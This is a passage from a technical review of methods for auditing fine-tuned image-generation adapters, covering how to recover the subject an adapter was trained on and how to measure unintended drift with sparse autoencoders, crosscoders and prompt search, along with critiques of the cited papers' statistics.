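$$\mathrm{SAS}(p)=\frac{1}{3|G|}\sum_{b\in G}\sum_{i=1}^{3}R_b(a_b^i\mid p)$$

Here $G$ is the set of groups present in the adapter and $a_b^i$ is the $i$-th entry from group $b$. For each layer in the group, SCOPE takes the highest $g$ among the entry's tokens, and $R_b$ is the average of these values. Three pools of 50 entries give more than seven trillion combinations, even ignoring word order. SCOPE searches them with an evolutionary algorithm that keeps 48 prompts at a time and recombines and alters the best ones for 100 generations. Three independent runs each contribute their top prompts and some high-scoring but dissimilar ones, including shortened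 versions.

In the second stage, both the adapted model and the base model render every prompt on the short list from the same five random seeds. SCOPE measures consistency as the average CLIP similarity between pictures from the same prompt, and drops the prompt if the adapted model's pictures are less consistent than the base model's. Comparing against the base model is fairer than using a fixed threshold, since some subjects naturally vary more than others. The $M$ surviving prompts are then ranked by

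$$\mathrm{score}(p_i)=\frac{1}{(M-1)R}\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_{r=1}^{R}y_{i,r}\cdot y_{j,r}+\frac{\lambda}{MR}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(1-y_{i,r}\cdot y^{0}_{j,r}\right)$$

where $y_{i,r}$ is the CLIP vector, scaled to length one, of the adapted model's picture for prompt $i$ and seed $r$, $y^0_{j,r}$ is the base model's counterpart for prompt $j$, $R=5$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The first term, called consensus, is high when different prompts lead to the same kind of picture. The second is high when that picture is unlike anything the base model produced.

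The winning prompts are rarely good English. For an adapter trained on the actor Brad Pitt, the prompt included "bradldpitt" and "deborpitt", and for an invented person called Elise Rowan, it contained both parts of the name. For a watercolour style, it combined "watercolour" with words for forests and landscapes. A reviewer doesn't need the exact trigger, as long as the pictures show what the adapter was trained to generate.

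### How closely the prompts reveal the subject

Qiu and colleagues measure success by a discrepancy, which is one minus the average CLIP similarity between the pictures from the recovered prompt and the mean of ten reference pictures. The adapter generated the reference pictures from its real trigger, so the discrepancy compares the recovered prompt with the trigger. It does not test how closely the pictures from either one resemble photographs of the person. SCOPE also ranks prompts with CLIP, so selection and evaluation use the same network.

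The main comparison used adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose triggers were readable names.

| Method | Information about the target | Real people | Invented people | Anime characters | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | None | 0.078 | 0.178 | 0.123 | 0.114 |
| PEZ | Example images | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.183 |
| VisDiff | None | 0.396 | 0.333 | 0.393 | 0.383 |

VisDiff describes in words how two sets of pictures differ. Here it compared pictures that the adapted and base models made from the same generic prompts and seeds, and its descriptions then served as prompts. This method can miss the subject entirely if none of the generic prompts produces it. DriftScope and CompCon, which also look for differences between models, did even worse, with means of 0.435 and 0.475.

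PEZ optimises a prompt to match given images of the target. It does not have access to the adapter, so it can describe an anime character but cannot find the word that makes the adapter generate that particular one. In one example, it recovered the anime look but missed the character. PEZ also needs pictures of the target, and a moderator who had them would already know what to look for.

On SDXL, SCOPE's discrepancy was 0.111 for real people, 0.212 for invented people and 0.173 for anime characters. Artistic styles were harder, with discrepancies of 0.264 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.249 on SDXL. Both style figures are close to 0.3, the limit Qiu and colleagues use elsewhere for counting a concept as found.

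Readable triggers made the task easier. Qiu and colleagues trained pairs of adapters on the same images of real and invented people, using a readable name as the trigger in one and a meaningless string in the other. Across both model families, the mean discrepancy was 0.129 with names and 0.252 with strings. Many adapters have no readable name to find, because DreamBooth uses rare tokens as identifiers. The second figure is probably the better guide to what a moderator can expect for these adapters, and it is still below 0.3.

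Most of the method's success comes from the weights. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the weight-guided search with randomly chosen words but kept the rendering stage, the mean discrepancy rose from 0.114 to 0.393, about the same as VisDiff's. Keeping the search but removing the rendering stage raised it only to 0.130. Within that stage, consensus mattered most. Removing consensus alone raised the discrepancy to 0.208, more than removing the whole stage did, presumably because the remaining ranking gives a higher rank to any picture unlike the base model's, including odd ones that no other prompt produces.

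The evolutionary search helped less. Combining the words that scored best individually gave 0.173, and drawing prompts at random from the same pools gave 0.135. Ignoring the text encoder's layers gave 0.131, a useful result because not every adapter changes the text encoder. Africa and colleagues found that about half of the adapters with detailed training records changed it.

SCOPE is also less widely applicable than these numbers suggest. It looks for one dominant subject rather than everything an adapter has learned, and it searches only short English words and phrases. Qiu and colleagues tested it only on U-Net models. In the survey by Africa and colleagues, 68.7 per cent of the adapters with a known base model were for FLUX, a newer family that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, and only 22.5 per cent were for SDXL or Stable Diffusion 1.5. Qiu and colleagues didn't measure the running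 time, and they warn that a failed search isn't evidence that an adapter is harmless.

### Checking a named suspicion

A moderator who already suspects a particular subject has an easier task, which is to test whether the fine-tuned model has learned it. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called PAIA. It compares how well the fine-tuned model and the base model remove noise from images of the concept, at stages of generation where the prompt has little influence. An unusual difference indicates that the fine-tuned model has learned the concept. PAIA needs no trigger and generates no finished images. Its average accuracy was over 92 per cent on 690 models from CivitAI, covering celebrities, cartoons, video games and films.

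Qiu and colleagues compared PAIA with SCOPE by testing each adapter for two concepts, the true one and a wrong one. PAIA received images of the concept being tested. SCOPE used the prompt it had already found, and counted the concept as a match if the discrepancy from the concept's reference pictures was at most 0.3.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
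| PAIA | 0.951 | 0.911 | 1.000 |
| PEZ | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.922 |

Precision is the share of yes answers that were right, and recall is the share of true concepts that the method recognised. The rates are consistent with a test with 51 adapters and 102 questions, in which SCOPE made two errors, PAIA five and PEZ six. These differences are too small to establish a ranking, especially since Qiu and colleagues had to write their own version of PAIA because no code was public.

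PAIA's errors were all false alarms, about one for every ten wrong concepts. That rate is tolerable when a moderator checks a single suspicion, but a moderator who doesn't know the subject and checks a list of a hundred celebrities would get about ten false alarms. The moderator could instead use SCOPE to find a likely subject and PAIA to check it, though neither paper tests this combination.

### Whether the subject dominates the leading directions

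Qiu and colleagues tested their assumption about the leading directions by rerunning the whole method with other pairs of directions. The two leading directions gave a mean discrepancy of 0.114, two random ones gave 0.334, and the two smallest components gave 0.398. The order was the same for real people, invented people and anime characters. Keeping one leading direction per layer gave 0.128 and four gave 0.127, so the choice of two is not critical.

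Africa and colleagues provide independent evidence from the output side of the decomposition. They trained 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on one subject from seven categories: faces grouped by age, genera of animals and plants, birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. They took only the first left singular vector, $u_1$, from the value matrix of each of the 16 cross-attention blocks, aligned the signs across adapters, and joined each adapter's vectors into one list of 12,480 numbers. They then used a simple classifier to predict the adapter's category from this list.

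The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen adapter from a category scores higher than one from outside it. Guessing would give 0.5. Averaged over the categories, $u_1$ alone gave 0.979, and adding the second and third vectors raised this only to 0.985. Using the overall size of the weight change in each layer instead gave 0.850.

Some of this success may come from easy categories. The singular values alone reached 0.959, even though they don't show which way the weights moved. The categories came from different image collections, and a classifier could pick up on differences in their composition and image quality. The test on age avoids this problem because all its adapters were trained on faces from one synthetic collection. In that test, $u_1$ distinguished adapters trained on children, youths and adults with an AUROC of 0.993. The classifier could not recover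 the rank, learning rate or optimiser from the same numbers, so they seem to reflect the training images.

To see what happens when an adapter learns two things at once, Africa and colleagues trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces. They then applied the age classifier, which had been trained only on unmixed adapters. Its estimated probability of "child" rose steadily with the share of child faces and passed 0.5 when that share was about 55 per cent. The leading direction appears to blend the two kinds of content roughly in proportion, as with the dog and the sofa in the earlier example. In another series, which added a few faces to an unrelated training set, a classifier could detect the faces once they made up 5 to 10 per cent of the images, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88.

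Neither group tested the case of a sofa that appears in every training photograph. Qiu and colleagues trained their own adapters on images that varied in pose, clothing and scene, with captions that described these details. Training could therefore associate those details with the words describing them, and the trigger with the person. The assumption is well supported for adapters trained this way, but much less so for one made from ten uncaptioned photographs taken in one room.

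### Predicting the training content from weights alone

SCOPE has to generate images before it can choose a prompt. Generating child sexual abuse material may itself be illegal, so a moderator checking for it needs a method that examines only the adapter's weights. The usual approach is to train a classifier on many adapters whose content is known. The classifier can assess a new file immediately, but only for what it was trained to detect.

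The ambiguity of $B$ and $A$ matters here too. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, gave an ordinary neural network the raw entries of the two factors, and it failed. Their own design, GL-net, multiplies the factors by learned matrices $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ that shrink each long side to about 32 entries, and then takes the product:

$$(\Phi BM^{-1})(MA\Psi^{T})=\Phi BA\Psi^{T}$$

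Any mixing matrix $M$ cancels, so all versions of the same adapter give the same small matrix. An ordinary network then makes the prediction from that matrix.

GL-net predicted five facial attributes with 91.3 per cent accuracy on 3,900 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, each trained on 21 photographs of one celebrity. The network that used the raw factors reached 72.4 per cent. In a second collection, each adapter had learned some of ten unrelated types of object. GL-net identified which ones with 90.4 per cent accuracy, while the network that used the raw factors did no better than chance, at 49.6 per cent. Multiplying $B$ by $A$ in full worked nearly as well as GL-net, with 89.1 and 88.9 per cent on the two tasks, but needs far more memory in large models.

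Singular values alone did poorly on both tasks, with 77.3 and 65.6 per cent. They were the best input for predicting how many types of object an adapter had learned, reaching 73.1 per cent compared with 46.8 for GL-net. A moderator who has recovered one subject could use such a count to judge whether the adapter is likely to have learned others. However, all the adapters in that collection had the same training settings, and different settings would probably also change the singular values.

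Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, wanted predictions that were not restricted to a fixed list of subjects. Their method, ProbeX, uses the weight change of a single layer. It multiplies this by a set of learned test vectors $q_l$ and combines the responses:

$$e=\sum_l M_l\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(P\,\Delta W^{T}q_l\right)$$

$P$ and $M_l$ are learned matrices (this $M_l$ is unrelated to the mixing matrix above), and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training brings the result $e$ close to CLIP's vector for the subject's name. To identify a new adapter, one compares its $e$ with CLIP's vectors for any list of names, which may include subjects that no training adapter had.

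Horwitz and colleagues trained 10,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion, each on 5 to 10 photographs from one class of the ImageNet collection. With 200 classes, mostly animal breeds, and 25 adapters per class, ProbeX named the right class for 97.3 per cent of new adapters. For 30 classes held out of training it still got 89.8 per cent right. With 1,000 classes and only five adapters per class, accuracy fell to 29.6 per cent on known classes and 50.5 per cent on 150 held-out ones. (Held-out classes came out ahead because the method had to choose among 150 names instead of 850.)

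The weights contained much more information than ProbeX extracted. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) introduced a successor, MVProbe, and tested both methods on the larger collection. ProbeX's accuracy was 35.8 per cent on known classes and 52.4 per cent on held-out ones, while MVProbe's was 97.9 and 98.0 per cent. MVProbe's accuracy still depended on the choice of layer, ranging from 62 to 90 per cent on the layers where ProbeX fell below 26 per cent.

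These experiments all used purpose-built collections, with one base model and often one training recipe, and results can drop sharply outside them. Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024), in *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, separated artistic styles by the weights of rank-16 adapters trained with identical settings. When Africa and colleagues applied the same procedure to the rank-16 adapters in their more varied collection, its AUROC was only 0.673. A new base model also requires a new classifier. Horwitz and colleagues found that adding models with a different ancestor to the training set worsened predictions for the original models. Training ProbeX for another base model takes under ten minutes, but requires labelled adapters made from that model.

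Another approach is to run the model without finishing any picture. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) start the adapted model from fixed random noise and record its internal activations over 30 denoising steps, typically for 512 or 1,024 noise samples. A classifier then uses these activations to predict what the adapter was trained to generate. In the comparison by Africa and colleagues, this method had an AUROC of 0.986 on the seven categories, slightly better than the 0.976 for $u_1$, but it was worse at distinguishing ages (0.967 against 0.993) and genera (0.860 against 0.987). Using both together gave 0.993 to 0.995 on the seven categories, so each provides some information that the other doesn't.

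Most adapters that a moderator screens will be unrelated to the material being sought, so a useful classifier must also avoid labeling them with high confidence. Africa and colleagues applied their age classifier to 627 adapters trained on other subjects, such as birds and textures. It gave none of them a probability above 0.7 for any of the three age groups, and the highest of the three probabilities averaged 0.37, close to the 0.33 expected from guessing. The researchers used age because it is a lawful stand-in for the material they want to detect, and they have not tested the classifier on adapters that produce that material. They also tried flagging any adapter that looked unlike the rest, which requires no labels. This worked for textures and scenes, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.92, but was no better than chance for the face adapters, at 0.49.

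## Finding what else the fine-tuning changed

Training an adapter on one dog can also change how the model draws cats, cars or landscapes. A direct check is to give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same prompts and starting noise, and then compare the pictures. Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024) did this in *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, using 10,000 user prompts from the public collection DiffusionDB. They had personalised Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ten subjects, including a lamp, a cat and a lighthouse, with about five photographs of each. Few of the prompts had anything to do with these subjects, yet almost all the pictures changed to some degree, and some no longer matched their prompt. The researchers call this open-world forgetting, because the base model can draw too many things for any list of tests to cover every possible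 loss.

They compared the pictures by the cosine between their CLIP vectors, which shows how much a picture changed but not in what respect. In their results, quantisation shifted the similarities about as much as DreamBooth did, even though it only stores the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory and teaches the model nothing. Describing a change requires a vocabulary of visual features, which sparse autoencoders can learn without labels.

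### Sparse autoencoders

At each position in the picture, a U-Net layer computes a vector with hundreds of entries. Single entries rarely correspond to anything recognisable, partly because networks seem to store more concepts than a vector has entries. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector in terms of a larger dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, give the two steps as

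$$h=S(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,h+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers, and $S$ sets most of them to zero to give $h$. The decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat x$ from the few that remain, and training minimises the error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2$. A feature is one entry of $h$ together with the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The entry measures how strongly the feature is present, and the column is its direction in activation space. If only two entries are non-zero, 3 for a feature that responds to fur and 2 for one that responds to grass, then $\hat x=3w_{\text{fur}}+2w_{\text{grass}}+b_{\text{dec}}$.

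Without sparsity, a dictionary with more features than $x$ has entries could copy every vector exactly with meaningless features. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) encourages sparsity by adding the sum of the absolute values in $h$ to the training loss. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps the $k$ largest entries of $h$ and sets the others to zero, which fixes the number of active features at $k$.

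People usually name the features by looking at the inputs that activate each one most. He et al. argue that this works less well for pictures than for text. A smile changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes together, so it is unclear which feature should count as "smiling". They add a second stage that uses labels to link each named concept to a small set of features.

Diffusion models also run the same layer at every denoising step. Some researchers train a separate dictionary for each step, while others share one across all steps. Yeung and colleagues take a layer's activations at six points during generation and subtract from each the part that a linear formula can predict from the previous one. The resulting features tend to mark when something new enters the image. Their dictionary for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 3,840 features, about 50 of them active at once, and accounted for 47 per cent of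 the variation in the original activations, compared with 58 per cent for the same design without the subtraction. Any change in the unexplained part would not show up in the features.

Shabalin and colleagues trained dictionaries on FLUX.1 Schnell, a 12-billion-parameter transformer. In their first attempts, more than 99 per cent of the features never activated, because a few dozen directions contained most of the variation in the model's activations. Rescaling the activations so that all directions varied equally reduced that share to under 30 per cent. Adding a feature's direction to the activations often produced the expected content, but only when the prompt was already related to it. For example, a feature for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect for "A person".

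All three groups trained their autoencoders on pretrained models. One could apply an autoencoder trained on a base model to the fine-tuned model's activations and see which features became stronger or weaker. But that autoencoder has no feature for anything the fine-tuned model represents in a new way.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids this gap by learning a single dictionary from both models at once. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed the method for language models. In the version that Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, describe, both models process the same input, and the crosscoder averages their encoded activations into one sparse list $z$:

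$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\!\left(\tfrac12\left(W_e^{\text{base}}x^{\text{base}}+W_e^{\text{ft}}x^{\text{ft}}\right)\right),\qquad \hat x^{\text{base}}=W_d^{\text{base}}z,\quad \hat x^{\text{ft}}=W_d^{\text{ft}}z$$

Each feature $i$ now has two decoder vectors, $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{ft}}$, and their relative lengths show which model uses it:

$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{ft}}\rVert}$$

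An $R_i$ near 0.5 means that both models share the feature, a value near 1 that only the base model uses it, and a value near 0 that only the fine-tuned model does. If the feature's vector has length 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 in the fine-tuned model, $R_i$ is 0.1, so the feature belongs almost entirely to the fine-tuned model. According to *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version usually produces these three groups, but the features of two language models with different designs separated less clearly. Because $R_i$ only compares lengths, it would stay at 0.5 if fine-tuning rotated a shared feature's vector without changing its length. It therefore makes sense to check the angle between the two vectors as well.

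Personalisation is a difficult case for this method. A crosscoder has a limited number of active features for each input, and training assigns them to whatever reduces the reconstruction error most. Most of them therefore go to content that both models represent all the time. If a new dog affects one activation in a thousand, leaving it out of the dictionary barely increases the error. One remedy, which *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses as a baseline, reserves a tenth of the dictionary for shared features. These have the same decoder vector in both models and a weaker sparsity limit, so they represent the common content and leave the other features to represent the differences.

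Kassem and colleagues go further and add a loss for the difference between the two models:

$$L_\Delta=\left\lVert (x^{\text{ft}}-x^{\text{base}})-(W_d^{\text{ft}}-W_d^{\text{base}})\begin{bmatrix}0\\ z_\Delta\end{bmatrix}\right\rVert_2^2$$

The zero stands for the shared features, which this term ignores, so the remaining features $z_\Delta$ have to account for the change. The training data also include each model's answers to ordinary prompts, since the effects of fine-tuning should be concentrated in those answers. On ten fine-tuned language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model usually included one whose direction strengthened or weakened the trained behaviour when added or subtracted. The researchers also added the direction to the base model. If the behaviour appeared, fine-tuning had probably made an existing ability more active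 instead of creating a new one.

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic may also leave a trace that is visible without a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, then averages the differences. For a language model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words closest to the resulting vector included "culinary". Mixing unrelated texts into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. DreamBooth's prior-preservation loss similarly adds ordinary pictures to the training, but only of the subject's class, so it might weaken such a trace in an image model without removing it.

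These comparisons all used language models. Shabalin and colleagues suggest a crosscoder for the two public versions of FLUX.1 as future work. Personalising a model on five photographs resembles the narrow fine-tuning in the language-model experiments, but it is not known whether the results carry over to a U-Net.

### Features of the finished pictures

*DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to study fine-tuned image models, but applies it to the finished pictures rather than the diffusion model's activations. An image-recognition network, DINOv2, turns each picture into a vector, which the autoencoder splits into features. Bohacek and colleagues originally developed this procedure to compare generated pictures with real ones. It needs only the pictures, so it works for any image model, but it cannot show where in the network a change took place.

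The researchers took 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB and generated a picture for each with both models, using the same starting noise. For each feature $k$, they then compared its average activation in the fine-tuned model's pictures, $\bar a'_k$, with its average in the base model's, $\bar a_k$:

$$\omega_k=\sigma(\bar a'_k-\bar a_k),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A feature with the same average in both sets scores 0.5. If a feature's average rises from 1 to 3, the difference is 2 and the score is $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx0.88$. A fall of 2 gives a score of about 0.12.

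To measure how much the scores vary by chance, the researchers also compared two sets of pictures from the base model that differed only in their starting noise. These scores were close to 0.5, whereas for most of the fine-tuned models, many features scored near 0 or 1. The fine-tuned models included versions of Stable Diffusion personalised on a dog with DreamBooth, Custom Diffusion and SVDiff, and others from which nudity had been erased. The control is strict because new starting noise changes every picture, while the two models in each comparison used the same noise. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the extreme scores.

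The scores are less informative about particular concepts. The paper plots their distribution but doesn't list the features at the extremes, so a reader can't tell whether the dog training affected grass, fur or brushstrokes. The scores also depend on the scale of the autoencoder's activations. If all the activations were twice as large, the difference of 2 would become 4 and the score would rise from 0.88 to 0.98, although the pictures would be the same. And a rare feature can disappear with almost no effect on its score. If a feature has an activation of 5 in one picture out of a thousand and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.005, and losing it completely gives a score of 0.499.

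### Losses in single classes

A feature can change without the model becoming worse at drawing anything. To test for lost abilities, both groups used the image models to classify real photographs. In the 2024 study, Laria and colleagues added noise to a photograph and had the model predict that noise with each possible class name as the prompt. They took the name that gave the smallest average error as the model's answer. If a model has lost the concept "frog", that prompt should no longer give the smallest error on frog photographs.

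On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, the base model classified 81.6 per cent correctly. The ten DreamBooth models averaged 75.9 per cent, even though all of them were trained with the prior-preservation loss. Accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 32.4 points, more than half of the net drop summed over all ten classes. With 50 test photographs per class, a single model's drop would be a multiple of 2 points, so the 32.4 must be an average over the ten models, which makes it less likely to be due to chance.

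The study's largest losses are less reliable. On Oxford Flowers, which has 102 kinds of flower, average accuracy fell only from 50.0 to 46.6 per cent, but the worst class lost 64 points. Each class had only five test photographs, so one photograph changes a class's accuracy by 20 points. The worst of the 102 classes is also more likely to be one in which the base model happened to get all five right. The abstract's figure of drops of up to 60 per cent comes from collections with similarly few photographs per class.

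*DriftScope*, by Laria and colleagues, uses another classifier. The image model generates 240 pictures of each class, and the average of their CLIP vectors becomes the prototype for that class. The classifier assigns each test photograph to the class with the nearest prototype. Laria and colleagues compared the resulting losses in accuracy with FID, a common measure of the distance between two sets of pictures, based on the average and spread of their image-recognition features. Their main example is SPM, a method that trains small add-on modules to erase a concept, here nudity, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID barely reflected the damage from SPM. It was only 3.6 between the base model's pictures and the edited model's, although the worst class on CIFAR-10 lost 18.9 points. FID did reveal the severe damage from another erasure method, EraseDiff, which had an FID of 321.6 and a worst-class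 loss of 91.9 points.

It is less clear whether SPM damaged that class. The researchers checked their feature scores against pictures made with new starting noise, but they report no such control for the classification test. Even an unchanged model would give slightly different prototypes from another 240 pictures, and the worst result among ten classes would probably look like a loss by chance. Eighteen points seems large for such an effect, but the researchers could have measured it by building the base model's prototypes twice, from different pictures. A class can also lose accuracy because another class's prototype moved. If the "dog" prototype moves closer to the cat photographs, some of them will be classified as dogs, even if the model draws cats as well as before.

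The evidence for personalised models is weaker still. For DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy on Oxford Flowers changed by an average of −2.88 points, with a standard deviation of 12.21. According to the caption, the standard deviation is across fine-tunes, each on a different subject, so it does not establish the paper's conclusion that most flower classes were unaffected and some severely damaged. The mean and standard deviation would be the same if five of ten fine-tunes raised accuracy on every flower class by 9.33 points and the other five lowered it by 15.09.

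If the caption is right, the number even suggests the opposite of concentrated damage. One class out of 102 can change the average by at most about one point. For a fine-tune to be 12 points away from the mean, at least a dozen classes must have gone from perfect accuracy to zero or the reverse, or many more must have changed by smaller amounts. The loss would therefore be widespread in some fine-tunes and absent in others. (A standard deviation across classes would fit the paper's conclusion better, so the caption may be wrong.)

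The two classifiers also give different results. In the 2024 study, the ten DreamBooth models differed from one another much less on Oxford Flowers, with a standard deviation of 2.49 points. On CIFAR-10, the average loss was 5.7 points in that study, while the average change in *DriftScope* was less than one point. The sets of subjects were not identical, but the choice of classifier probably matters more. It is still plausible that personalising a model damages some classes more than others, mainly because of the 2024 results on CIFAR-10.

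### Changes in colour and background

A fine-tuned model can still draw a recognisable car but change its colour, make or surroundings. In the 2024 study, Laria and colleagues called this appearance drift. They generated 1,000 pictures for each of 19 prompts, such as a car, a beach or a street, and compared the colour distribution of the base model's pictures with that of each fine-tuned model's. The distance averaged 0.56 for DreamBooth, compared with 0.11 between two sets of pictures the base model generated from different starting noise.

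An FID value means little without the unchanged model's score for the same prompts and number of pictures. In the same control, two sets of pictures from the unchanged model already had an FID of 31.3. DreamBooth increased it only to 46.0, while KID, a related measure less affected by the number of pictures, rose from 0.01 to 1.41.

When the researchers varied the background colour in the training photographs, the colours of generated pictures shifted with it, even for concepts unrelated to the subject. They show this only with examples, but it is directly relevant to whether a model has also learned the wallpaper. A few pictures of unrelated things, made with both models from the same starting noise, may reveal a colour cast that would be hard to see in pictures of the subject.

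How much a model drifts depends on the extra pictures used for prior preservation. Without them, the DreamBooth models scored 63.2 per cent on CIFAR-10. Fifty pictures raised this to 76.1 per cent, and 2,000 to only 77.1, still below the base model's 81.6. The 2024 study proposes a change to the second term of the DreamBooth loss:

$$\lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z'_{t'},t',c')-\epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'},t',c')\rVert$$

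Here $\theta^*$ stands for the base model's weights. The original term trains the model to predict the noise added to the extra pictures, so it still changes the weights even if the model has not drifted. The new term is zero when the two models make the same prediction. It raised the CIFAR-10 score to 81.0 per cent and reduced the colour distance to 0.30, while likeness to the subject stayed about the same. But it has to be applied during fine-tuning, so it doesn't help someone who has only a finished adapter.

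### Searching for words that drifted

All these checks depend on prompts or classes chosen in advance. DriftScope, the tool after which Laria and colleagues named their paper, instead searches for words whose pictures have changed. It compares the two models' cross-attention maps, which contain the softmax weights that link each position in the picture to each token of the prompt. For a prompt $p$ and several samples of starting noise $z_1,\dots,z_S$, the difference is

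$$D(p)=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{\ell}\left\lVert A^{(\ell)}_{\text{base}}(p,z_s)-A^{(\ell)}_{\text{ft}}(p,z_s)\right\rVert_1$$

where $A^{(\ell)}$ is the map of layer $\ell$. The prompt consists of a template such as "A photo of a" followed by a gap. A language model trained to fill gaps in sentences supplies the missing word, and DriftScope puts a few adjustable vectors in front of the template to influence its choice. Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step, so the method replaces it with a smooth approximation during the search. It can then calculate how to adjust the vectors to increase $D$, while both image models stay frozen. To save time, it runs only the first four denoising steps, which largely determine the layout of the picture.

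The researchers ran the search 100 times for each of five templates and kept the five words that came up most often. After DreamBooth training on a dog, these were "baby", "tune", "owner", "body" and "line" for Stable Diffusion 1.5. For version 2.1 they were "dog", "woman", "cat", "car" and "photo", and for version 3.5 "bible", "dragon", "car", "report" and "devil". The tool can also search for the smallest difference, to find words that should have stayed stable. The researchers then generated 100 pictures per word with each model, using the same starting noise, and compared the pairs. Each row of the table gives averages over six fine-tuned or edited models.

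| Method and base model | LPIPS, high-drift words | LPIPS, low-drift words | CLIP similarity, high-drift | CLIP similarity, low-drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

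The search worked for SPM. Images for its high-drift words changed more than twice as much on LPIPS as images for its low-drift words, and many of the high-drift words were related to the erased concept. When Van Gogh's style was erased, they included "painting", "painter", "poet", "picasso" and "moon". For DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, the gap was small compared with the standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.18. On 3.5 there was almost no gap, so there is no good reason to think that fine-tuning on the dog photographs changed images for the high-drift words "bible" and "devil" more than images for the low-drift words "couple" and "family".

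The word lists for Stable Diffusion 3.5 point to the same problem. After training on a car, "girl", "woman", "man" and "boy" were among both the five most and the five least affected words. Only the dog model's two lists had no words in common. The tool ranks words by how often the search ends on them, and the language model probably suggests common words for people whether the search is for the most or the least affected words. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, "target" was among the high-drift words for four of the six subjects (a sofa, a ring, a book and a toy unicorn). This weakens the paper's claim that the words are specific to what the model learned.

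The gaps may be small because DreamBooth changes almost everything. Even the low-drift words had LPIPS values of 0.44 or more, compared with 0.14 for SPM. A comparison with randomly chosen nouns would show whether the search finds anything unusual, but the paper doesn't include one. The attention maps also miss part of the change. They depend on the query and key matrices, but many adapters change value matrices, which affect the maps only indirectly, by altering the picture features that reach later layers and steps.

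Stable Diffusion 3.5 also scored higher than 2.1 on a measure of picture quality and match to the prompt, by almost the same margin for high-drift words (0.69 against 0.39) as for low-drift words (0.71 against 0.42). The paper concludes from the high-drift scores that 3.5 resists drift better, but 3.5 may simply produce better pictures. The paper doesn't report scores for the unmodified base models, which could show which explanation is right.

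Even a reliable list of words would not identify the training subject. When Qiu and colleagues used DriftScope to look for an intended concept, they found that a detected change may not be that concept. The list also doesn't show how the pictures changed. To find that out for "bible", a user would still have to generate pictures with both models and look at them.

### Describing a difference in words

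*Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) presents CompCon, a method for describing both a visual difference between two models and the kind of prompt that causes it. Dunlap and colleagues designed it for separately trained models, such as PixArt and SDXL-Lightning. They found that PixArt tended to add flames for prompts about strong emotions, while SDXL-Lightning did not. PixArt also tended to add wet streets for prompts about loneliness.

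A model that can read images first looks at grids with one model's pictures above the other's and suggests attributes that appear more often in the top row. CompCon then checks each suggestion with CLIP. An attribute $a$ counts as a difference for a prompt if

$$s(a,I_1)>t\quad\text{and}\quad s(a,I_1)-s(a,I_2)>\delta$$

where $s$ is the similarity between the attribute and a model's pictures, and $t$ and $\delta$ are fixed thresholds. Both conditions are needed. The first requires the attribute to be visible in the first model's pictures, and the second requires it to be clearly weaker in the other's. A language model then compares prompts that produced the difference with prompts that did not, describes what the first group has in common, and writes new prompts to test the description. After several rounds, CompCon keeps the description whose prompts produced the difference most often.

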